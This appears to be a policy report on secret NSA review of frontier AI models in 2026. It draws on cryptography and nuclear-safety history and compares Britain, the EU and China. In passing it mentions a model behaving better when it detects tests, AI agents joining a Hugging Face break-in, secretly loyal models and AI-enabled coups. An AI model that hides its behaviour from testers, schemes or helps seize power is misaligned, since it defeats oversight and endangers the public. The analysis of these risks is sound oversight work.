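### The NSA and the 56-bit key

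The NSA's two jobs, breaking codes and protecting them, were easier to combine when each government had its own code machines. Now a foreign ministry, an American bank and an army supplier may all use the same encryption software. If the NSA finds a flaw in that software, keeping it secret helps the agency read the ministry's messages but leaves the bank and the supplier open to attack by anyone else who finds the flaw.

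In 1973, the National Bureau of Standards asked companies to propose a standard cipher for government and business. Few replied, and it had to ask again the next year, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. IBM offered a promising design, and the bureau asked the NSA to help evaluate it. The result was the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

The NSA improved part of the design by helping to strengthen the S-boxes, the tables that scramble the data. Academics who published a powerful new method of attack in 1990 found that these tables resisted it unusually well. But the NSA also wanted a shorter key, the secret number that locks and unlocks a message. It asked IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, according to a passage quoted in the encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard* and apparently taken from the NSA's own declassified history, Johnson's *American Cryptology during the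 Cold War, 1945-1989*. The NSA and IBM settled on 56 bits.

Each bit removed from a key halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the 56-bit key had 256 times fewer possibilities than the 64-bit one. In 1998 a privacy group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. At that speed, the machine would have needed about 20 months to search the same share of the possible 64-bit keys, but only 13 minutes for the 48-bit key the NSA had wanted.

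Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, later found no technical reason for the shorter key, which did not make DES any faster. In his assessment for *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a review by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, he also suggested that the key may have been an early sign of the NSA's mixed motives. The episode is consistent with the NSA wanting a cipher strong enough to stop most attackers but not the NSA itself.

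### Civilian standards in law and in practice

In 1984 President Reagan gave the NSA a large role in protecting government computers that held sensitive but unclassified information. Congress thought this went too far. The Computer Security Act of 1987 made the National Bureau of Standards, soon renamed NIST, responsible for civilian standards and left the NSA to give technical advice.

Two years later the agencies signed a memorandum that weakened this division. A joint group, half chosen by each agency, would review NIST's security methods before they became public. If the agencies could not agree within 60 days, either could take the dispute to the secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and it might then go to the president. "No action" was allowed until the dispute was settled. Felten thought that if this amounted to an NSA veto, it was improper and possibly inconsistent with the law. A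 revised memorandum in 2010 dropped the procedure.

The NSA also openly tried to build government access into commercial products. In 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a secret NSA cipher. Two government offices would each hold half of every chip's key, so police with legal authority could combine the halves and listen in. The government let five outside experts examine the cipher, and they found no serious flaw.

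The following year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to bypass the police access. Each call carried a data field that identified the chip, protected by a checksum of only 16 bits. A user could try false fields until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average, and then make encrypted calls that the police could not unlock. Buyers had little reason to want the chip anyway, because they could get encryption without a government key, and Clipper had effectively failed by 1996.

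### A trapdoor in a civilian standard

Computers need unpredictable numbers to make secret keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard with several methods for generating them, including one from the NSA called Dual_EC_DRBG. This method used two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. The computer multiplied both points by a secret number s, then used sQ to produce its output and sP to produce its next secret number.

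Anyone who chose the points so that P = dQ, and kept d private, could predict everything that followed:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

Multiplying the output point by d therefore gives the next secret number. The method discarded 16 bits of each output, so an eavesdropper first had to recover them, but a computer can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities. The NSA had supplied both P and Q.

Researchers pointed out the possible trapdoor in 2005 and found in 2006 that the output was not properly random. NIST could have reduced the randomness problem by discarding more bits of the output. This would also have made the trapdoor impractical, because each extra discarded bit doubles the number of guesses needed. The NSA said there was no need, and NIST, which had no specialist in elliptic curves at the time, took the NSA's word for it. The Defense Department was already using the method.

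According to NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, NIST asked whether it thought Dual_EC_DRBG had a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to include a method that could have one. In September 2013, documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden described a programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. Within days NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, and in 2014 it removed the method from its draft standard. Felten concluded that a trapdoor was "highly likely", but that NIST had acted in good faith.

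Felten rejected the claim, which some people use to defend trapdoors, that only the NSA could use the suspected ones. An example came in 2015, when the network company Juniper discovered unauthorised code in its firewalls, which used Dual_EC_DRBG. Researchers found that an intruder had replaced Q with a different point. The intruder could then have decrypted customers' traffic.

Standards that may have been sound also came under suspicion. The NSA had also supplied the starting values for NIST's recommended elliptic curves, including P-256, the curve at the centre of public guesses about the 2026 encryption pause. Felten saw no evidence that the NSA had picked secretly weak curves, but he could not rule it out and wanted NIST to generate new ones in public.

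NIST had already shown how to choose an encryption standard openly. In 1997 it invited cryptographers worldwide to propose a replacement for DES and let everyone try to break the candidates. It chose a Belgian design, now called the Advanced Encryption Standard, which the NSA later approved for top secret information. According to NIST, it revised its procedures after the trapdoor scandal and finished in March 2016. The Visiting Committee also urged it to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

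### Deciding which flaws to reveal

The U.S. government uses a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to settle conflicts over whether to disclose newly found software flaws. An agency that finds a flaw nobody has publicly reported submits it to a board. Members consider how many people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do and how useful it is for spying. If they vote to disclose it, the government tells the software company, within seven business days when possible, according to EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017). Otherwise, agencies can keep the flaw secret and use it.

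The board includes the Commerce Department and Homeland Security as well as the NSA, CIA and FBI, so the NSA cannot decide alone. But the NSA runs the board's secretariat, and the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) lists the secretariat's duties as preparing agendas, managing the flow of information and keeping records. Some flaws never reach the board because of agreements with foreign partners.

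The White House published the rules only in November 2017, after the government had lost classified hacking tools and criminals and others had used them in large attacks (The Washington Times, 2017). In one of these, the WannaCry attack of May 2017, hackers used a stolen NSA tool to spread a program that disrupted British hospitals and many other organisations. The NSA had reportedly warned Microsoft about the flaw it exploited after losing the tool, and Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it.

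The process is "policy not law", as Andi Wilson of the think tank New America said in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017), so any president can change it with a signature. Outsiders also find it hard to judge how well it works. The first annual figures to become public showed that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many it kept secret.

### Rickover's reactors

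Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the Navy's reactor programme for more than 30 years, and his record is strong evidence that a military body will not always sacrifice safety. His office designed the reactors, bought them, trained the crews and set the safety rules. The Navy has accumulated more than 7,000 years of reactor operation without a known reactor accident that harmed the public. Much of the evidence is secret, but a large release of radiation in a foreign harbour would have been hard to hide.

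Rickover held posts in both the Navy and the AEC, so an admiral who wanted a ship sooner could not easily overrule him. He interviewed officers himself before accepting them for nuclear duty. His representatives watched the shipyards and reported directly to him, and his examiners could fail a ship's crew. The AEC's outside safety panel also reviewed his reactors. When he left in 1982, President Reagan preserved the arrangement with an order that gave his successors eight-year terms, and Congress later wrote it into law.

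The Soviet navy had a similar need for working submarines, and its sailors also lived next to the reactors, but the danger to its own people was not enough to make it careful. It had several serious reactor accidents. In 1961 the submarine K-19 lost its reactor coolant at sea, and at least eight men soon died of radiation poisoning after improvising a repair.

The loss of USS Thresher in 1963, with 129 men on board, showed that Rickover's rules could not protect a submarine from every danger. Investigators thought a pipe had probably burst and the reactor had then shut itself down, leaving the submarine without enough power to reach the surface. Afterwards, Rickover's office shortened the procedure for restarting a reactor. The Navy also created a separate safety programme for hulls and pipes, and it has never lost a submarine certified under that programme.

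### Locks on nuclear weapons

In late 1960 members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy visited NATO bases in Europe. They found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, sometimes with a single American sentry to stop anyone from taking off with them. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, travelled with the group. Afterwards he and the committee promoted a device being developed at the Sandia weapons laboratory that kept a weapon from arming until someone entered a code. Senior commanders could hold the code elsewhere.

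Many officers objected to putting code locks on nuclear weapons. They feared that a lock might jam or that the code might arrive too late in a surprise attack, and some took the idea as an insult to their discipline. President Kennedy overruled them in June 1962 and ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. His order probably succeeded partly because the locks made it easier to keep those weapons near the front, so the locks served the military's purpose as well as safety.

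The military resisted for much longer where presidents pressed less hard. Strategic Air Command bombers did not get such locks until the 1970s, and the Navy kept them off its submarine missiles until the 1990s, relying on procedures that required several people to act together. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that the Air Force set the launch code of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros for years, which would have made that code useless as a safeguard. The Air Force denied it. Blair's account, if true, shows that an order from the top can change the equipment without changing how people use it.

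### Conditions behind the good and bad outcomes

| Case | Who could stop or change the work? | Could outsiders check the evidence? | Would a failure be obvious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breeder reactor near Detroit | The AEC's commissioners, who wanted it built; the expert panel only advised | Not before the permit | Yes, after an accident |
| Emergency cooling | The AEC's commissioners | Only after news of the tests came out | Perhaps not until a real accident |
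| Dual_EC_DRBG | NIST, which deferred to the NSA | Yes, in part | No |
| Advanced Encryption Standard | NIST | Yes | Probably, because specialists were looking for one |
| Naval reactors | Rickover's office | A few, in secret | Usually, to the crew |
| Locks on weapons in Europe | The president | The Joint Committee and the weapons laboratories | Yes, but possibly too late |

Outside review helped most when the person in charge was willing to act on it. Researchers publicly warned about Dual_EC_DRBG before NIST published the standard, but their warnings made little difference because NIST trusted the NSA more than the critics. The AEC's outside experts also raised good questions about the breeder reactor, but they could only give advice.

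Agencies can learn from visible failures, but one that waits for them may learn too late. Navy crews could often see when something had gone wrong, and the loss of the submarine Thresher led to better rules. By contrast, the locks on nuclear weapons came before any known theft or unauthorised launch, because politicians had visited the bases and seen the danger for themselves.

Authority matters in every case, but it isn't enough. The AEC's commissioners had plenty and used it to speed up construction. Rickover also wanted reactors built, but he treated an accident as a threat to the whole programme and had enough independence to delay a ship. It is hard to tell how much of his success came from these arrangements and how much from his unusual personality, although the good record has continued for more than 40 years under his successors.

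### How far does the comparison with AI go?

The biggest difference is that private companies build frontier AI. In 1946 the government owned nearly everything needed to make nuclear energy, and in the early years of commercial power it owned the reactor fuel and lent it to companies. Rickover was his contractors' main customer, and he could refuse a reactor he didn't like. AI companies own their models, employ most of the people who understand them, and have many other customers. An American security agency that reviews a new model may have to rely on the knowledge of the organisation it is supposed to check, as NIST did with elliptic curves.

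Because private companies build frontier models, the NSA also has less reason to defend a bad design than the AEC did, though it still wants to use the models. The AEC was judging reactors it had promoted and bombs it had built. Several AI companies have asked for the means to slow down, whereas electricity companies mostly complained about delays.

A Geiger counter can detect a radiation leak from a reactor, but no equally simple instrument can detect an AI model that behaves well only during tests. The Navy also had time to learn from small faults because reactor designs stayed in use for decades, while AI companies replace their best models within months.

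Encryption is the closer comparison in some ways, because it is also software that private companies sell around the world. The failure of the Clipper chip suggests a government cannot easily impose a product when buyers have alternatives. But one programmer could write a strong encryption program on an ordinary computer, while training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips. Governments therefore have a better chance of controlling frontier models than they had of controlling encryption, at least until someone copies the models' weights.

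## Who can check a decision made in secret?

Courts, Congress, inspectors general and the press can all check a US security agency, but they have to find out about a decision before they can question it. Secrecy makes that harder when the agency wrongly clears a model than when it wrongly blocks one. If the NSA holds back a safe model, the developer knows and has a reason to complain. If the NSA clears a dangerous model because the government wants to use it, the developer gets the approval it wanted, and others outside the government may not know there was a problem.

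### A phone call to a developer

Suppose a company called Northfield trains a new model and offers it to the government under Executive Order 14409. The NSA's director determines that it is a covered frontier model. Three weeks later, an official calls and asks Northfield to hold the release, but nobody at the company has the clearance to hear why. Northfield agrees because it could lose a defence contract and many foreign customers.

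The official may be right, and the model may have found a new way into power stations. But he may also be protecting a competitor, or punishing Northfield for something its chief executive said on television. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, accuses the administration of playing companies off against one another and retaliating against AI developers.

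The opposite mistake might start with NSA testers who notice that the model behaves better when it detects a test. Their colleagues want to use the model against foreign networks, so the agency raises no objection and Northfield releases it on time.

### Reasons and appeals

The executive order gives Northfield no right to an explanation, because a standard clause in the Federal Register text rules out enforceable rights. The clause doesn't cancel rights under statutes or the Constitution, but Northfield would have to find one that applied. Because the threshold is classified, the company also could not tell from its own model's score whether competitors had faced the same standard.

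A formal order would give Northfield more ways to contest the decision. The Commerce Department normally has to tell a company why it intends to refuse an export licence, as far as national security allows, and give it 20 days to reply. The company can then appeal to the under secretary in charge of export controls. But that official works for the Commerce Secretary, who signed the June letter to Anthropic. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the government's secret rules, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with that letter.

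In August five Democratic senators asked what notice the government would give developers and what chance they would have to rebut or appeal its decisions. Their letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) also asked how officials record informal requests to change a model, which may come with hints about export controls. Without such records, later investigators will have little to examine.

Smaller companies are worse off than Northfield. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that much of the industry does not know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) adds that companies the White House had not briefed might avoid the reviews because they knew too little about them.

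### What could a judge review?

The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires federal agencies to invite public comments before they adopt a rule. But it exempts rules that involve "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States", and it has a similar exemption for formal hearings. The exemption depends on what an agency is doing, so the NSA could not claim it for everything. A test of cyber weapons would probably qualify, but a rule about selling software to American hospitals might not.

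This exemption removes the duty to consult the public, but it doesn't stop judges from striking down a rule that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's powers. Some laws also remove most of this judicial review, as the Export Control Reform Act did for the Anthropic customer that sued in June.

Northfield has a more basic problem, because if officials only make a polite request, there is no final decision for a judge to review. They might not even need to ask. In *Locked Down*, an August 2026 essay, Leicht expects officials to drag out their tests and return calls on Monday instead of Friday.

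Northfield could argue that the request was really a threat. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that officials cannot coerce private companies in order to punish views they dislike. The ruling would help Northfield if the official was punishing its chief executive's remarks, but much less if he was worried about hacking. The Supreme Court has not decided whether releasing a model is protected speech.

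If the request became an order, Northfield would do better to challenge the government's authority than its assessment of the model's danger. Since 2024, judges have had to decide for themselves what most regulatory statutes mean, and no statute clearly lets officials block a model's domestic release. Judges defer to the government much more on questions of danger. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a case about a worker's security clearance, the Supreme Court said that courts are traditionally reluctant to intrude on military and national security decisions unless Congress has told them to.

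Northfield could have a constitutional right to see some of the evidence. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. Two years later the D.C. Circuit ruled that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. But the court did not review the president's conclusion, and in Northfield's case the unclassified evidence might be a single page.

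Suing over a dangerous model that the NSA had cleared would be even harder. A plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury that has happened or is about to happen. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged a surveillance law and lost because they could not show that the government was about to intercept their own messages. Someone who feared Northfield's model would have the same difficulty, and might not know that the NSA's testers had found anything.

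### When the evidence is a state secret

The government can also keep evidence out of a lawsuit by claiming the state secrets privilege. The head of the department must make the claim personally, and the judge must agree that there is a reasonable danger of exposing matters that should stay secret for national security. The judge may dismiss the case if it cannot continue without the evidence.

The leading case on state secrets shows how secrecy can hide a mistake. In 1948 a bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia, killing three civilian engineers and several airmen. The engineers' widows sued and asked for the accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court accepted the Air Force's claim of secrecy without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures but revealed little about the equipment.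 An appeals court still rejected the families' claim that the government had committed fraud, so the Air Force may have been too cautious rather than trying to cover up its failures.

### Asking for the records

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, and agencies must release them unless an exemption applies. Protect Democracy used it on 7 August to ask for the framework for testing covered models, and sued on 1 September. On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office refused to release any of the 30 records it had identified, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

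| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security (Exemption 1), another secrecy law (Exemption 3), internal deliberations and legal advice (Exemption 5) |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice (Exemption 5) |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | National security (Exemption 1), another secrecy law (Exemption 3), confidential business information (Exemption 4) |

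The government gave the draft order as its record of the legal authority for the framework. That draft predates the order Trump signed, so these offices apparently identified no later document explaining which law they were acting under.

Exemption 1 covers only information that officials have properly classified. Yet in August a White House official spoke to Axios as though the framework were unclassified, saying this did not mean officials were "going to broadcast" it. Officials may have classified it later. The rules that President Obama issued in 2009 allow this even after someone has requested a document, if a senior official takes part. They also forbid classifying information to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. A judge can check by reading the documents privately, but judges often accept a detailed sworn statement from the agency instead. By early November,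 Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the refusal.

The government based its Exemption 3 claim on a 2015 law about sharing information on cyber threats. The Justice Department acknowledges in its list of Exemption 3 laws that courts sometimes disagree about whether a particular law qualifies. The NSA, which Protect Democracy did not sue, has much stronger protection under the National Security Agency Act of 1959. That law covers information about the agency's activities, and courts have read it broadly. A request for the NSA's file on Northfield would almost certainly fail.

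### What Congress learns

The National Security Act of 1947 requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant failures. In extraordinary circumstances, he can limit reports on covert action to eight congressional leaders. The phone call to Northfield would not count as covert action, because covert action aims to influence conditions abroad. It might not even count as an intelligence activity, because reviewing an American product before its release looks more like regulation. If the NSA's lawyers took that view, they could say the agency had no duty to report the call. Executive Order 14409 adds no reporting duty.

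Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren, Warner Press Commerce Secretary Lutnick on Reportedly Pushing Out Key Officials*, 2026), was among the senators who asked in August which officials make these decisions and under what law. Private briefings had probably left gaps, though he may have wanted public answers to questions that officials had already answered in private. Two Democratic senators were still asking in October about the industry's influence on the framework (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026). Senators in the minority can write letters, but they usually cannot issue a subpoena without help from the majority.

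Pressure to publish has also come from outside the Democratic Party. More than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework in September, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), argues that lawmakers need to see the framework while they write rules for frontier AI.

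Even a full briefing may change little if the people briefed can't discuss it elsewhere. For years the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, with approval from a secret court that heard only the government's side. The intelligence committees knew about the programme, and Senator Ron Wyden objected to the government's secret reading of the law but could not tell the public what it was. Edward Snowden leaked the programme in 2013, and within two years an appeals court had ruled that the law never authorised it and Congress had voted to end it. A federal privacy board with access to the classified record found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States.

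The Congressional Research Service noted that the executive order relies on existing funds, so Congress could get more information by attaching a reporting requirement to the next budget. Leicht wants Congress to pass a law soon, even an imperfect one, because laws written in a crisis tend to give the executive more power. His example is the Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of September 2001.

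### Inspectors general, whistleblowers and the press

The NSA's own inspector general can read classified files and interview staff, so that office is the most likely to discover that managers had ignored a tester's warning about Northfield's model. The inspector general can recommend changes but cannot order the NSA to withdraw its clearance of the model.

The Pentagon's inspector general can also investigate, but the defence secretary can stop an investigation into intelligence matters to protect national security, provided Congress receives notice. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

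A worried NSA tester could also use the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. The complaint must describe an "urgent concern", which excludes differences of opinion about public policy. The NSA might argue that a dispute over how much risk to accept is a policy difference. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld a complaint about Trump's call with Ukraine's president after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not qualify as an urgent concern. The committees learned of the complaint only because the inspector general told them it existed.

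Northfield's staff have different protections. A California law in force since January 2026 protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks to state or federal authorities. But it doesn't let them reveal classified information, so an employee who told a reporter what the NSA had found could go to prison.

A reporter who published a leak would be safer than the source. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But a story based on unnamed sources may be impossible to check, as with VandeHei's report that the administration had rejected several models.

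### The case for secrecy

Publishing the NSA's reasons could do serious harm. If Northfield's model had found a flaw in the controls of many power stations, every hostile intelligence service would learn from an announcement where to look. Even a list of methods in the NSA's advice was enough for cryptographers to start guessing in December which encryption had become weaker. Publishing the benchmark could also help a developer train a model to score just below the threshold.

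Secrecy usually only delays the spread of such knowledge. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. He thought a mistaken ban would restrict the press, but mistakenly allowing publication could do irreversible damage. The government dropped the case about six months later, after other people had published similar information. Rival AI developers are only months behind, so a new ability may not stay secret much longer than that, but a few months could be enough to repair the power stations.

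National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a conference in August that there were "specific security concerns" about advanced models and that the industry had been sensitive to them, CyberScoop (2026) reported. Those concerns are a good reason to hide what a model can do, but a much weaker reason to hide who decides, how long a review can last or whether a company can appeal, since none of that would help a hacker. Protect Democracy's complaint asks for these procedural rules but does not ask for the classified benchmark.

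Whether to publish the list of trusted partners is a harder question. Customers and competitors could use it to spot favouritism, but hackers could also learn from it which companies have an unreleased model.

Some conservatives also object to the secrecy. In The Blaze's *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026), the engineer Stephen Pimentel is willing to assume that the agencies are capable and acting in good faith, but he still thinks the order gives them "all the power, a fraction of the accountability".

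### Could secret control help a few people seize power?

Wrongly blocking Northfield's model would cost its investors money, but a habit of secret control might threaten democracy. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group seize power, or let elected leaders remove the limits on their power.

The argument starts from the fact that coups have always needed many people. Soldiers have to obey, and officials have to carry out orders they know are illegal. If each participant has a 2 per cent chance of exposing the plot, a plot that needs 500 people has about a 1 in 24,000 chance of staying secret (0.98^500), while one that needs 20 has a 67 per cent chance (0.98^20). These figures are only illustrative, because real plotters choose people they trust, but AI that replaced most of the participants would remove most of the people who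 might refuse.

Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A president or a company's chief executive could replace staff with AI systems that obey no one else. Someone could secretly train a model to serve their own interests, and the hidden loyalty might spread as government offices adopted the model. Or a small group could have sole access to a model that is extremely good at hacking, designing weapons or planning strategy.

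An agency that controls releases in secret can more easily keep access to a model for itself. If it can test Northfield's model early and delay everyone else's access, its officials could be using the model while the public thinks it is unfinished.

Leicht thinks this control could become hard to reverse. A government with the best models could use them to watch for rival developers and track advanced chips. As more information became classified, the agencies could also argue that only they had the expertise to decide, and outsiders would have no way to disprove this.

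There are good objections. A government still needs people to hold a street or guard a prison, so the most dramatic version of this scenario depends on AI and robots improving a lot. The NSA doesn't own the models it tests, and NSPM-11 directs agencies to buy from several companies. If the government stayed out, a few company executives might end up with the same power. Davidson and colleagues worry about this too, and a security agency might be the first to notice a chief executive training a secretly loyal model.

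These objections weaken the case against any government control more than the case against secret control by a few officials. Davidson and colleagues want independent experts to check models for hidden loyalties, and several separate institutions to have access to the strongest systems. An agency could take part in this arrangement without controlling it. The proposal does not include giving everyone the most dangerous models, which would help terrorists too. The case against secret control holds even if today's officials aren't planning a coup, because their successors would inherit the same powers.

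### Checking decisions without publishing everything

After the phone records scandal, Congress told the secret surveillance court to appoint outside lawyers with security clearances in important new cases, unless the court found a reason not to. Congress also required the government to release public versions of the court's major opinions. A similar panel of outsiders with clearances could be set up for AI and include people who test models for deception. Its members could read the NSA's results, question Northfield's engineers, and tell Congress if they disagreed with the agency.

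The panel would need protection from the people it was checking, because the executive branch grants clearances and can take them away. In January 2025 Trump removed the three Democratic members of the privacy board that had examined the phone records programme, leaving the board without enough members to do much of its work.

Some of the panel's findings could become public after a delay. Security researchers who find a software flaw often give the company 90 days to fix it before they publish. AI companies can also explain a serious failure quickly. OpenAI had published a 37-page report on the Hugging Face break-in by 26 August, about six weeks after the incident. According to Protect Democracy, the independent testers METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and found that roughly 700 AI agents had taken part in the attack.

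A delay is less useful for a danger that nobody can fix, such as a model's ability to design a pathogen. Even then, the government could publish how many models it had held back, for how long and under which law. It could also let a hold expire after, say, 30 days unless the panel agreed to extend it, so officials would have to justify a quiet request like the one to Northfield.

A time limit doesn't help if the NSA clears a dangerous model. The panel would also have to review decisions to clear models, and do so without waiting for a complaint, since Northfield would have no reason to make one. Few companies build frontier models, so the panel could probably examine every case.

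## Who holds this power in Britain, the European Union and China?

The European Union has the clearest legal power of the three, because since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make a company withdraw a dangerous frontier model from the EU market. Britain has a strong testing institute, but it cannot stop a release. China's internet regulator can keep an AI service from the public, but outsiders don't know who in Beijing could order a company to slow down its research.

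| | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can test a frontier model? | The AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees | The Commission's AI Office, by legal right | The Cyberspace Administration of China, for public services |
| Who can delay or withdraw it? | No body has a power made for this | The Commission, within the EU | The same regulator, for public services; unclear for anything else |
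| Security services | Lend the institute expertise | No role in the AI Office's powers; some national governments involve theirs | Security ministries enforce network rules, and party security bodies have influence over the regulator |
| Military AI | Follows the Ministry of Defence's own rules | Outside the AI Act if its use is exclusively military | Outside the rules for public services; the military has its own channels |

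### Britain can test but not forbid

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and put it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry that also promotes the technology industry. The institute tests whether models can help people build weapons or break into networks, and whether they might evade human control. Developers give it access voluntarily. In November 2024 the institute and its American counterpart published the results of joint tests they had run on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, though Anthropic could legally have released the model whatever they found.

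In February 2025 ministers renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and not on bias or free speech. It continued to work on loss of control, and that July it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. In November 2026 it warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute saw no reliable proof that these methods will work on more powerful systems. A security body can evidently study loss of control if that is part of its remit, but it is not part of the NSA's role under Executive Order 14409.

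British intelligence has been close to this work from the start. The head of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, sat on the advisory board of the taskforce that became the institute. Ministers told the renamed institute to draw on GCHQ's cyber security centre and a Ministry of Defence laboratory. These bodies can supply classified information and expertise, but the institute answers to a civilian minister.

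If a developer ignored its warnings, the institute could only tell that minister, who would have few good options. A 2021 law on national security and investment lets the government block deals that would transfer sensitive technology. Ministers used it in 2022 to stop the University of Manchester from licensing camera technology to a Chinese company. But a company that sells chatbot subscriptions is not selling its subscribers the underlying technology. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can ask a court to block some online services that fail to deal with illegal content, but that power is poorly suited to a model whose main danger is its ability to hack.

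Britain has no general AI law, so its armed forces do not need an exemption from one. The Ministry of Defence has set its own requirements for dependable AI since 2024. As in the United States, the department that uses the systems therefore also writes the rules for them.

### Burnham's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that countries should agree on one principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for what he calls the Manchester Compact:

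- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hopes to reach agreement while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He offered the institute's help to other countries and to AI companies, and asked the companies to be transparent. He created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and his government's latest budget put another £500 million into several areas, including frontier testing and cyber defence. He did not announce a power to block a model. The four guardrails set no limit on how fast companies may build AI and do not mention military systems.

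Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, endorsed the call, VandeHei and Allen reported. Trump will be harder to persuade. In September he told the UN General Assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in AI, hours before Burnham told it that Britain could be an "honest broker" on global AI standards, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Most frontier companies are American, so a compact without the United States would miss most of the models it was meant to cover.

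### The European Union can withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, would reach that total in about two weeks. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

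The AI Office, a civilian part of the Commission, enforces these duties. Its officials can demand documents and, if those don't settle the matter, test the model themselves or appoint independent experts to test it. For these tests, they can require access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then require the company to reduce the danger, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

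No US body has comparable powers written for frontier models, but the Commission's are new. The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reported that a separate law in July 2026 postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. Those rules are in a different part of the Act.

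The Commission's power also applies only within the EU. It could make an American developer withdraw a model from the EU market, but the developer could continue training a successor in the United States. Companies do not need the Commission's approval before they release a model.

The law is least clear about models that stay inside a company, like the OpenAI prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in. The law's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Yet its preamble says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, so a company and the Commission could each cite the text to support opposing positions.

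The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. If a police force later used a military system to investigate burglaries, the Act would apply to that use. A company that sells the same model to military and civilian customers must therefore still follow the Act in its civilian business.

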